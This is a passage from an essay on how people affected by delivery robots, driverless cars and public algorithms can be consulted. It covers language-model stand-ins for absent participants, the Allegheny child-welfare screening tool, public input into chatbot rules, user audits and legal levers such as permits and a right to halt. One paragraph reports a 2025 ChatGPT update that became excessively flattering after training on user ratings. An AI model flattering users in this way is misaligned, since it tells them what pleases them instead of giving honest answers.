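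In supported decision-making, a supporter helps a person understand a question and express her own answer, whereas an advocate speaks on her behalf. English law on mental capacity requires people to try all practicable ways of helping someone decide before they treat her as unable to. It also accepts that she may be able to decide even if she can remember the relevant information only for a short time. The same idea works in consultations about robots, although the law was not written for them. For example, a man with dementia who meets a delivery robot on his way to the shop can judge it that afternoon, even if he has forgotten the encounter by the evening.

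The supporter might walk the route with him, ask one question at a time and note whether he steps into the road or becomes distressed. Asking again on another day, with a different supporter, would help show whether the answers are his own or the supporter's. If he still cannot express a view, an advocate may have to speak for him. He should choose the advocate if he can, and otherwise someone independent of the company should. Starship says its Accessibility Advisory Panel brings disabled people's experience into the company's work. The value of such a panel depends partly on who appoints its members, since a company that appoints them can also replace them.

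### Can a few people speak for a group?

A developer could accept these measures and still object, with some justification, that a handful of wheelchair users do not represent every wheelchair user, let alone every disabled pedestrian. *Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) asked users of canes, walkers, mobility scooters, manual wheelchairs and motorised wheelchairs to judge images of pavement barriers, and to compare pairs of images by how confident they would feel getting past each barrier. The researchers used the results to build different profiles for personalised maps, because one map could not serve everyone equally well. Needs may even conflict. A wheelchair user wants a level crossing, while a blind pedestrian may rely on a kerb or textured paving to tell where the road begins.

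The number of people needed depends on what the organiser wants to learn. If one wheelchair user in ten has met a certain problem, an organiser who talks to 20 wheelchair users chosen at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one who has met it (1 − 0.9²⁰). With five people, the chance is 41%. Talking to 20 people can therefore uncover most reasonably common problems, but it can't measure precisely how common each one is. One person is enough to supply a counterexample, so Ackerman didn't need to represent anyone else to show that a robot was waiting in the wrong place.

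The objection also applies to the developer, because the few engineers who chose where the robots would wait did not represent pedestrians in general either. If the developer thinks 20 wheelchair users are too few to justify a change, it should recruit more and keep robots off the ramps in the meantime. A few people's judgements are a weaker basis for settling a trade-off, such as how long a blind pedestrian should put up with a humming robot so that she can hear it coming. The organiser needs a larger sample and people from both sides to settle that kind of question.

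### The burden of being asked

Repeated consultation can wear out the people it should help. In the invented district above, only 12 wheelchair users got through every barrier. If five robot companies each invite all 12 to four sessions a year, each person is asked to attend 20, on top of being blocked on the way there. Paying them helps, but the sessions still take up their time. They may also stop coming if they have to keep reporting the same fault. In Pittsburgh, three wheelchair users reported the same one within a month.

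Asking people only once would not work well, because the guide-robot study suggests that some views and some faults emerge only with use. But much of the repetition is avoidable. A city could run one panel for all the operators and require them to share its test cases. Each operator could then rerun those cases after every software update, and return to the panel only when a verdict changes or the robots move into a new kind of street. People should be able to skip a round without losing their place, and should hear what happened to their last objection before anyone asks for another. Some developers would prefer to spare people altogether by asking a language model instead, but that raises other problems.

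Operators can also look for faults themselves. One operator in Chicago changed how its robots behave near bus shelters after a crash, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*. It did not need to convene the passengers first. A company could likewise search its recordings for every wheelchair user whose path a robot blocked. That would save disabled people's time but somewhat reduce everyone's privacy. CBS News reported that two lawsuits in Chicago accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting facial and hand data through their robots' cameras, which both companies deny. Checking whether robots block kerb ramps requires no images of people, because an operator that knows where the ramps are and where its robots have been can count the seconds each robot spent standing on one.

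## Can a language model stand in for people who are absent?

A language model can answer thousands of pairwise comparisons overnight, for much less than it costs to bring 20 wheelchair users to a meeting. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models, three of them commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost, which one estimated at about a thirtieth of the price of workers on an online platform. Eight were meant to make data more diverse by simulating particular groups, and six were meant to protect people from harm. For a developer who finds care-home residents hard to reach and does not want to upset them, all four motives favour using a model instead.

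A *language-model stand-in* is a language model asked to answer as a given person or group would. It can apply a criterion someone has already stated, predict a known individual's answers, or simulate a group from a label such as "wheelchair user". The evidence is much better for some of these uses than for others.

### Applying a stated criterion

Standing in for stakeholders is easiest when the model is told which outcomes to compare and in what order, as GPT-4o was when it judged power-grid designs in SEED-SET. Parashar and colleagues checked the judge's reliability by varying the model and its temperature, a setting that controls randomness. This test can show whether the verdicts stay the same, but not whether a real stakeholder would accept them.

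Most criteria leave more room for guessing. "A robot should not keep me waiting in the road" does not specify whether two seconds counts as waiting, so the model has to supply a threshold.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test. People wrote down their opinion on a public question, then rated a summary of other people's opinions, partly on how well it captured their own. Language models were given each person's opinion and the summary, and tried to match that person's ratings. The correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. A small model trained on thousands of such ratings reached about 0.48. People's ratings are noisy, so no judge could have reached 1, and rating a summary is vaguer than comparing two cost figures. Still, a developer should not assume that a model can apply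 a stakeholder's view just because it has read her opinion. She knows what she meant, so she can check a sample of the model's verdicts.

### Predicting a known person's answers

The most informative study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), compares a model's predictions of people's answers with the answers they gave. It recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys, a personality test, five experiments and some economic games for real money. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, which received some of this information about each person and tried to predict answers it had not seen. The participants answered again two weeks later, to measure how often their own answers stayed the same.

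| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers to 150 survey questions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Language model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Language model with a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Language model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Language model with other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Language model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
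| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

An accuracy of 60.4% is only slightly better than always picking the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Compared with that baseline, demographic details added fewer than two correct predictions out of 150. The interview and survey together added about 20, which is two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the consistency of the person's own answers.

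The interview and survey did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share. The average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.21 when participants repeated the games themselves. Choosing between an ambulance patient and a pedestrian may be more like these games than like a survey question about confidence in institutions. Park and colleagues balanced their sample by age, gender, race, region, education and political party, but not by disability.

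The larger problem is that the better stand-in requires an interview with the person it represents. A wheelchair user who can spare two hours for that interview could use them to judge traces instead. The interview saves her time only if the developer can reuse it for many later questions. A resident who cannot manage a two-hour conversation would be represented only by the demographic version.

Using a person's existing writing would avoid the interview, but the evidence that this works is poor. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as that person. Neither adding the posts nor using longer extracts consistently improved the predictions. The models were GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, all fairly old, so a newer one might do better.

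The study also shows that an average can hide poor predictions for some people. The models predicted people near the middle of each personality scale better than people at the ends, for whom they often gave values close to the middle. Suppose 90 residents rate a robot's night-time checks 3 out of 5, and ten rate them 1 because the checks frighten them. A stand-in that answers 3 for everybody has an average error of only 0.2, but it misses all ten residents who would object.

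### Speaking for someone in a discussion

A stand-in could also argue on a person's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, built agents that interview a person and then represent them in a discussion with other agents. In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four priorities on topics such as AI and privacy. Each person tried joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving an interview to a single AI system that then wrote the policy alone.

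Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct participation, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single system. The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. The paper's other two measures of satisfaction give smaller figures: about 58% when participants compared the three processes at the end, and 40% in ratings during the discussions.

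These results are encouraging for people who would otherwise have no voice, and participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But the experiment did not test whether an agent would give the answers its person would have given. The other speakers in the "direct" discussion were also AI agents, so the experiment did not compare agents with a meeting of people. One participant complained, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled," and participants split evenly when asked to choose between agents and a discussion with other humans.

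That complaint matters for less powerful stakeholders, because how a person instructs an agent affects how much the agent wins. Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of discussions in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large acted as agents for simulated people. Agents had more influence if their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, or told them to ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later. Claude had the most influence and Mistral had the least.

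In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used agents from Google's Gemini family, the final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a simulated person's wishes when that person had an agent in the group than when they did not. Each extra ten words per message brought it another 0.36 points closer, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent. A care-home resident who gives short, polite instructions could therefore have less influence than a confident neighbour, even if both agents understood their people perfectly. The organiser could reduce this advantage by giving every agent the same length limit and manner and rotating the speaking order.

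### Simulating a group from a label

The stand-in that requires the least human input is a language model given a prompt such as "answer as a blind person living in America". *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers to such prompts with those of 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities, including people with impaired vision, and four models: Llama-2-Chat 7B, Wizard Vicuna 7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

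When the models answered as people with impaired vision, they often sounded more like the imitators than like the people themselves. This happened in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models) on what life is like with impaired vision, and in 27 of 48 on political questions. Asked about immigration, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border, as if blindness must shape a blind person's opinion on everything.

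The models also made groups look too uniform. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. Similarly, a simulated "wheelchair user" asked about pavement robots might always complain about blocked ramps and never about a robot that came up behind her.

Wang and colleagues trace both faults to training. Text on the internet seldom identifies its author, so much of what a model learns about blind people comes from sighted people writing about them. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which favours typical answers. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as people's. Using a typical name instead of a label often improved the answers for Black men and women, but this method can't be used for blind people because names don't indicate blindness.

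Wang and colleagues ran their models in 2023 and expected the faults to persist in newer models trained in the same way. The results from Park and colleagues partly support this. Given only demographic details, Claude Opus 5.5 still gave answers that varied too little and tied people's attitudes too closely to their politics. Adding the interview and survey answers removed a little over half of each distortion. However, Park and colleagues measured patterns in survey answers, not whether a model sounds like an outsider.

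Group simulation can work better where there are plenty of surveys to learn from. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its system predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly in 84.3% of cases, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. On questions left out of training, but from surveys the system had seen, its predicted distribution of answers was off by 4.5 percentage points, only about one point better than using the national figure for every group, which was off by 5.6. Comparable surveys probably don't exist for wheelchair users' views on where a robot should wait.

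Language models can also lose minority views when they summarise what people have said themselves. Zhu and colleagues had 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, summarise 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. The summaries gave worse coverage to people who thought their view differed from most Americans'. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. Splitting the opinions at random gave a gap of at most 0.002, so the difference is probably real. But its size is uncertain because the scores came from the trained judge with the 0.48 correlation. People in the minority often expressed themselves hesitantly, which can make their objections easy to leave out of a summary.

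### What accuracy cannot supply

Agnew and colleagues would object to replacing a wheelchair user with a language model even if a future model predicted her answers perfectly. A participant can refuse to give her data, leave the project, complain or resist, and a developer who uses a stand-in either takes over these powers or abolishes them. For example, if the developer asks whether a robot should wait on the ramp for five seconds or ten, she can reply that it should not be on the ramp, and she can tell a newspaper if the developer ignores her.

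A developer could prompt the model to challenge the questions as well as answer them. But the developer writes the prompt, and can delete an awkward answer and run the model again without anyone knowing. The university could not delete Emily Ackerman's complaint about the robot in Pittsburgh in this way, because she made it in public.

A good reply to this objection is that the realistic alternative to a stand-in is often no representation at all. Most wheelchair users in a district will never attend a consultation, and a crude simulation whose output includes ramps is better than a design meeting where no one mentions them. This reply is convincing only if the developer would not otherwise have asked real people. Wang and colleagues cite a warning that when prediction becomes easy, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome. Some people may be glad to hand over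 that work, but someone has to ask them first, as Agnew and colleagues point out.

### Preparing the questions

The case for stand-ins is strongest before real participants are involved. Wang and colleagues, despite their criticisms, accept that researchers may want stand-ins for pilot studies, and Park and colleagues list piloting among the uses of simulation. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue more generally that AI should help people understand an issue and express their views, for instance by translating or summarising, without making judgements for them.

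For example, an organiser might have 200 traces of a delivery robot and enough time for wheelchair users to judge 50. Suppose the wheelchair users would reject 40 of the 200, and a stand-in flags 30, including 24 of those 40. Showing people the 30 flagged traces is a good use of their time, since most contain a real problem. But the other 170 traces contain 16 more problems, and the study would miss all of them if the organiser showed only the flagged traces. If the organiser fills the remaining 20 places at random from those 170, there is an 88% chance of including at least one of the 16.

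A stand-in can also help find unclear wording or a likely conflict between two groups. Its output at this stage need not enter the ethical model, because people will judge the actual cases.

### Checks before a stand-in changes the model

A developer who wants to train the ethical model on a stand-in's answers should first compare those answers with the under-represented group's own answers about the same kind of scene. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a small group barely affects it. If a stand-in judges 90% of 400 pedestrians without disabilities correctly but only half of 20 wheelchair users, its overall accuracy is still 88%.

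The test must also include scenes where the group disagrees with the majority. If wheelchair users share the majority's verdict on 80% of scenes, a stand-in that copies the majority will score 80% while getting every disputed scene wrong. On the disputed scenes, the stand-in should score higher than it would by always giving the group's most common answer, and nearly as high as participants do when they are asked again and compared with their own earlier answers. The developer should also check whether the stand-in's answers vary as much as real people's do, and check its results separately for people with strong or unusual views.

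Next, the developer should swap the order of the two options, reword the prompt and try another model. Agnew and colleagues note that language models tend to favour the first option in a list. If such changes reverse a verdict, the verdict reflects the set-up rather than the group's views. Because people's views and the models both change, a stand-in that passes needs retesting after any update and whenever the robots start doing something new.

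Simulated answers also need a label that distinguishes them from real ones. If 980 simulated answers were added to those of the 20 wheelchair users in the earlier survey example, the margin of error would appear to fall from 21 percentage points to 3, but only 2% of the answers would come from real wheelchair users.

All this means recruiting some of the people the stand-in was supposed to replace, so developers still have to reach them the first time. The stand-in could then spare them from answering similar questions repeatedly. Agnew and colleagues would also have participants help set the agenda and supervise their substitutes. In practice, a wheelchair user should be able to read, correct and withdraw what a stand-in has said for her, and the developer should then refit the ethical model without the withdrawn answers.

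## What makes a developer act on the feedback?

Even if the wheelchair user's verdicts are steady, her ethical model fits them, and she and the ambulance patients have agreed on a cautious manoeuvre for narrow streets, the manufacturer can still leave the car as it is. The loop that Akintunde and colleagues proposed corrects a test, but it doesn't oblige the manufacturer to change the car in response to the results.

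A stakeholder who objects to a system's ethical model might have three powers. The first is to be heard, which means that the developer receives and records her objection. The second is to change the model's rules or weights through her objection. The third is to stop the system, which she can do if the developer needs her consent, or the consent of a body that acts for her, to use it.

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban renewal, ranked such powers in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). The bottom two of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, only appear to involve people. Above them are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism because the people in charge can listen and then do as they like. The top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give people a growing share of the decision.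 The power to stop a system belongs near the top of the ladder, above being heard, which belongs in the middle.

People can influence a model without having any power over it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI reported that a training signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. These users had helped to change the model, but OpenAI decided how to interpret their ratings.

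### Who counted as the community in Allegheny County

The best-documented case of feedback from people with little power concerns a public agency. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When somebody phones to report suspected child neglect, the tool combines more than 100 facts about each child from county records, including jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care, into a score from 1 to 20. The current version estimates how likely the child is to enter foster care within two years, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. Deciding which facts should count against a family is also an ethical choice, although the designers treated the tool as a prediction.

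In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 documents about three American public systems, including eight documents about this tool. They found none in which the scored families appeared as participants. They took "the community" to mean county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. They also found no record that the county had considered the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger. At community meetings, presenters had explained that the tool used only data the county already held.

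The county's own account is more favourable. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings about the project. Three early ones were for "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open, and the county invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The county says feedback from the meetings influenced the project throughout. The director of KidsVoice, a local charity that represents children in the welfare system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had attended several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously.

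Pandey and Saxena's main quotation from the county's account stops just before the part about the three open meetings. Their list of community members also closely resembles the list of people whom evaluators interviewed in December 2016, who may not be the people who came to the meetings. Some parents may well have attended, but the county's account doesn't record whether any did, what they said or which comment changed the tool. Its budget of about $1.19 million has lines for design, technology and two evaluations but none for public involvement, although staff may have done that work as part of their jobs.

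### What families said when researchers asked

Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to people's discomfort with algorithms. In her slides on this research, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) reported that participants approved of offering young mothers services such as home visits, but were "wholly opposed" to mentioning a statistical tool in the offer. Pandey and Saxena use this research as evidence of what the county left out. Two of its authors had been on the team that designed the tool, so the research was not independent, and it was published three years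 after the tool's launch.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency on *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*. They held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly child-welfare workers and parents whom agencies had investigated, and asked whether predictive tools should exist at all. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Most participants lived in New York or California, and 13 joined through an organisation for affected parents, so the figures don't measure opinion among parents in Allegheny County.

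The workshops are more useful for what participants proposed. Several wanted to use the same data to judge the agency. One said that if a family has had six open cases, the agency has failed to help it six times. Others suggested a tool that tells teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, or giving the money directly to families. Some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. Most of these proposals would have been outside the scope of a consultation about which variables to include in the score.

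The county did later consult families about Hello Baby, a separate programme that uses data to identify families and offer them help. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) says that discussions began in 2017 and that "all input was incorporated into the development process". The claim about input is unlikely to be literally true if any participants disagreed, but the consultation does show that the county could reach families when it chose to.

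### The staff had a feedback loop and the parents did not

The county's call screeners can report a score that looks wrong. Evaluators surveyed them twice, and the county rebuilt the tool in 2018, partly in response to the evaluations. Supervisors can also overrule the score. Under the first version, the county investigated only 61% of the cases that the tool marked for "mandatory" investigation. Pandey and Saxena cite an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that the workers' judgement reduced it to 9%.

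Parents cannot do any of this, because only the call screener and the supervisor can see the score. The county restricts access to protect families from stigma. That aim is reasonable, but the restriction also keeps parents from rejecting a score and so excludes them from the feedback loop.

The county can reply that the tool has worked. The evaluation it commissioned from Stanford University found no rise in the share of children investigated, better identification of children who needed help, and a smaller gap between Black and white children in the number of cases opened. The county also says that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits goes with a lower score, so the tool does not simply penalise poverty. These findings matter in deciding whether to keep the tool, but whether an agency should use a family's benefit records in this way is a question of values that accuracy measures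 can't settle.

Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem a *legibility trap*. An agency can account only for what it records, and it sets the categories before anyone speaks. A comment about data security fits an existing category, but "do not build this" fits none, so it goes unrecorded. Their evidence comes from documents, which cannot show whether officials acted on comments they heard in a meeting but did not record, but the mechanism is plausible.

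The testing loop could have the same problem, because it accepts only verdicts on traces. A parent who thinks the county should not score families at all might reject every verdict, and the learning module would treat her answers as noise or as a wish for lower scores. An organiser should therefore record a refusal of the whole system separately and send it to whoever can cancel the project.

### When the public helps to write a chatbot's rules

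Companies that build language models have sometimes invited the public to help write the rules that guide a model's answers. These rules are an ethical model written in ordinary language, so participants can see whether their suggestions are included.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults who broadly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those supported by groups with different opinions, and reworded them as principles. They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own.

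The two sets of principles overlapped by about half, with the public's version putting more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as capable as the other model. It was an experiment rather than a product, but when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this project on respect for disability rights.

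OpenAI published a comparable exercise, called collective alignment, in August 2025. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to questions on which people's values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It reported that participants mostly agreed with the document, and used the disagreements to propose changes.

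| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| What participants did | Voted on rules and proposed their own | Ranked answers and explained their choices |
| What changed | An experimental model, then one principle for a product | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| What the organisers left out | Statements without support across groups | Some proposals, including wider use of tailored political content |
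| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI |

The disability principle is perhaps the clearest example in this field of a public judgement becoming part of a widely used system's ethical model. It also concerned a group with little power. But most people agree that a chatbot should respect disabled people, and agreeing requires almost no sacrifice. A rule that made every driver wait longer for wheelchair users would probably not have passed a filter that required support across groups.

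Participants in both projects could change the model only with the company's permission. Each company chose the questions, decided which answers to adopt and could remove them later. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some answers, which gives participants something specific to dispute.

### Testing without an invitation

Stakeholders can test a system themselves without waiting for an invitation. *End-User Audits* (Lam and colleagues, 2022) describes IndieLabel, a tool that lets people without technical training test software that flags toxic comments. A user labels a small number of comments. The tool then predicts how she would label thousands of others, shows her where the software probably disagrees with her, and helps her write a report.

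Seventeen non-technical participants tried it. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and some that auditors had rarely reported. For example, the software missed veiled forms of hate and flagged slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed. The predictions are a kind of stand-in, but the user can check them against her own opinion. *WeAudit* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) extended user auditing to generative AI and let users build on one another's findings.

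These methods suit software that anyone can query from home. A black-box test needs no source code, but the tester still has to give the system situations and see how it responds. She can do this with a chatbot, but a parent cannot do it with the Allegheny tool, which runs only on the county's records and shows its scores only to staff. IndieLabel also relied on a dataset of training comments that kept each rater's labels separate, which someone had to release first.

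The most detailed outside examination of that tool, the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, was possible because the county cooperated. At the researchers' request, the county shared records with about 800 variables each, along with the weights of several versions of the model. The researchers found that ordinary design decisions had large effects on families.

One such decision was to give a whole household a single label. The researchers imagined a household with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores were 5, 10 and 18. Even if a report concerned only the youngest, the county's rules would label the household high-risk because of the eldest child's score. In the data, these rules put 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the high-risk group, a difference nobody could have discovered by phoning the hotline.

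The researchers had the county's data for their audit, but they could not make the county respond. They asked it for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when they published.

Robots and cars fall somewhere in between, because they operate in public but their software and recordings are private. The list below is a rough guide.

- **From the street**, a person can film robots, time how long they block a ramp, and check whether a reported fault has returned.
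- **With a vehicle or robot to test**, a group can stage safe scenes, such as a wheelchair approaching at different speeds. It would need the owner's permission or its own machine.
- **With the developer's simulator**, it can test dangerous scenes, such as an ambulance behind the car and a pedestrian on the pavement.
- **With the recordings**, it can find out whether the machine failed to detect her or detected her and carried on.

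Street observation works best for common faults. If robots block a ramp on 5% of crossings, a person who crosses 30 times has a 79% chance of finding a ramp blocked at least once. But if she finds none blocked, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. An update the next day could also make her results out of date without her knowing.

A home-made simulator would not solve the problem of dangerous scenes. Even if its street were accurate, she would learn little about a particular car unless the car's actual software were driving in it. The proposed testing loop therefore needs the developer for the ambulance scene.

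### Can a weak consultation do harm?

Some critics think consulting people without giving them power is worse than not consulting them at all. Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues raised a similar concern about co-optation in *Power to the People?* (2022). After such a consultation, the organisation can truthfully say it consulted the community, and anyone who objects later seems to be reopening a settled question.

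Some participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops suspected the researchers of this. One speculated that the tools' inventors were running the study to learn the likely objections and prepare answers to them. The researchers had said they were independent, but the suspicion still seemed justified to them, given how much earlier work had involved agencies.

A long and fruitless consultation can exhaust the people who take part, as happened in Detroit. The police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. A coalition of civil rights groups then opposed it at several council hearings. In September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased and that the city was using it against Black residents. A councillor replied that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council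 extended the contract. Petty later described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that repeatedly asking people to speak and never answering them is a harm separate from the harm the system does.

But imperfect participation has repeatedly revealed problems that experts missed. Participants added environmental harm as a consideration in a car's goal function, even though they had no power over it, and one wheelchair user's public complaint led a university to pause its delivery robots. Boycotting every consultation without a veto would have prevented both contributions. People can also use what they learn in a weak process to organise a stronger one. In Detroit, the coalition's campaign led to a 2021 ordinance that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology.

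Both arguments have merit, and which one applies depends largely on whether the decision is still open. Asking wheelchair users where robots should wait is useful if the operator can still move the robots or withdraw them. If the operator has already signed a five-year contract and will change only the colour of the flag, it should say so in the invitation, so that people can decide whether they want to spend an afternoon on that. Hiding this misleads participants and will make them harder to recruit next time.

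### What can oblige a developer to act

Oakland, in California, is the strongest of Pandey and Saxena's three cases. Its ordinance forbids the city council to approve a surveillance technology until it has considered the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that gave public input some force there:

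1. The law provided for a refusal before any particular proposal came up.
2. The reviewing body was legally independent of the police.
3. The police had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
4. The review continued every year after approval.

They attribute all four to years of local political organising. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed some version of such a law by 2021.

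This example covers only one city, and the commission's power there is limited. The council has to consider the commission's advice but doesn't have to follow it, so the council holds the veto. Pandey and Saxena describe no case in which Oakland refused a technology. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit contended that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had requested. Detroit's ordinance has a further gap, because it lets the police act without council approval in "exigent circumstances", which the police themselves define.

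Other devices can put pressure on a developer at different points.

| Device | Where it exists | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement or permit terms | Surveillance laws such as Oakland's; permits for driverless cars | A private buyer may demand nothing |
| Published response to each concern | Occasional, and voluntary | The answer can be "no" |
| Independent audit | Allegheny County commissioned two evaluations | Whoever pays usually chooses the questions |
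| Legal right to complain | EU AI Act; vehicle-safety regulators | The complainant has to show that somebody broke a rule |
| Right to halt | City councils, regulators and courts | Seldom belongs to the people affected |

**Procurement terms** are useful because a developer wants the contract. Mushkani proposes that cities require AI suppliers to disclose what a system decides, give auditors access, and get the system approved again after updates or when the contract expires. The same terms could be conditions of a permit for delivery robots or driverless cars to use the street.

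Stakeholders' test cases could become part of such a contract. The contract might bar the operator from releasing a version that fails any of the twelve scenes the wheelchair user has recorded, and require it to answer each new counterexample within 30 days. Her ethical model would then serve as an acceptance test for each release. The city would need its own access to the simulator so that it could run the tests itself instead of relying on the operator's results. The contract should also let her add more scenes.

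Publishing a response to feedback takes little work. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that the department published a formal response to an ethical analysis by two academics. The department could have answered parents' objections in the same form. A useful response would list each concern in the person's own words and say what the developer changed or, where it changed nothing, explain why and name who made the decision. The developer could still refuse to make changes, but journalists, councillors and courts would be able to see the refusal.

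**An audit** produces evidence, but somebody else has to act on it. The commissioned evaluations in Allegheny County examined accuracy, workload, racial disparities and the staff's experience, but not whether the county should have built the tool. Letting affected families set some of the questions would be a modest change to the auditors' contract.

**Rights to complain** about AI so far exist mostly in law rather than in practice. As Frik and colleagues note, the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Anyone who believes someone has broken the act can also complain to a national authority. But collecting complaints does not ensure that anyone acts on them. A law that took effect in July 2026 has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in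 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Cars fall largely outside these duties because the EU approves them under separate rules.

In the United States, anyone can report a suspected vehicle defect to the federal road-safety regulator, which can order a recall. This process suits a car that fails to detect wheelchairs. It is much less suited to a car that detects them but treats their users' time as unimportant, because that car may be working as its designers intended.

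**A right to halt** is the most powerful device. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had to take its driverless cars off the state's roads, whether or not it agreed. But only the state held this power. It acted after a serious injury, and would be less likely to act over a long series of blocked ramps.

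People without a formal right sometimes stop a system by organising. Stapleton and colleagues mention that parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, campaigned against and blocked an algorithm meant to assess which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system. Their success depended on time, allies and confidence, which a care-home resident may lack.

For people like her, the most useful arrangement is probably permission that expires unless renewed, as in Chicago's pilot scheme for delivery robots. To renew it, the operator has to show what it did about the objections on record. Under a right to complain, the resident has to notice the fault, prove it and persist while the robot stays in use. The body that decides on renewal needs paid staff, access to the traces and somebody who will go to the care home and ask people there.
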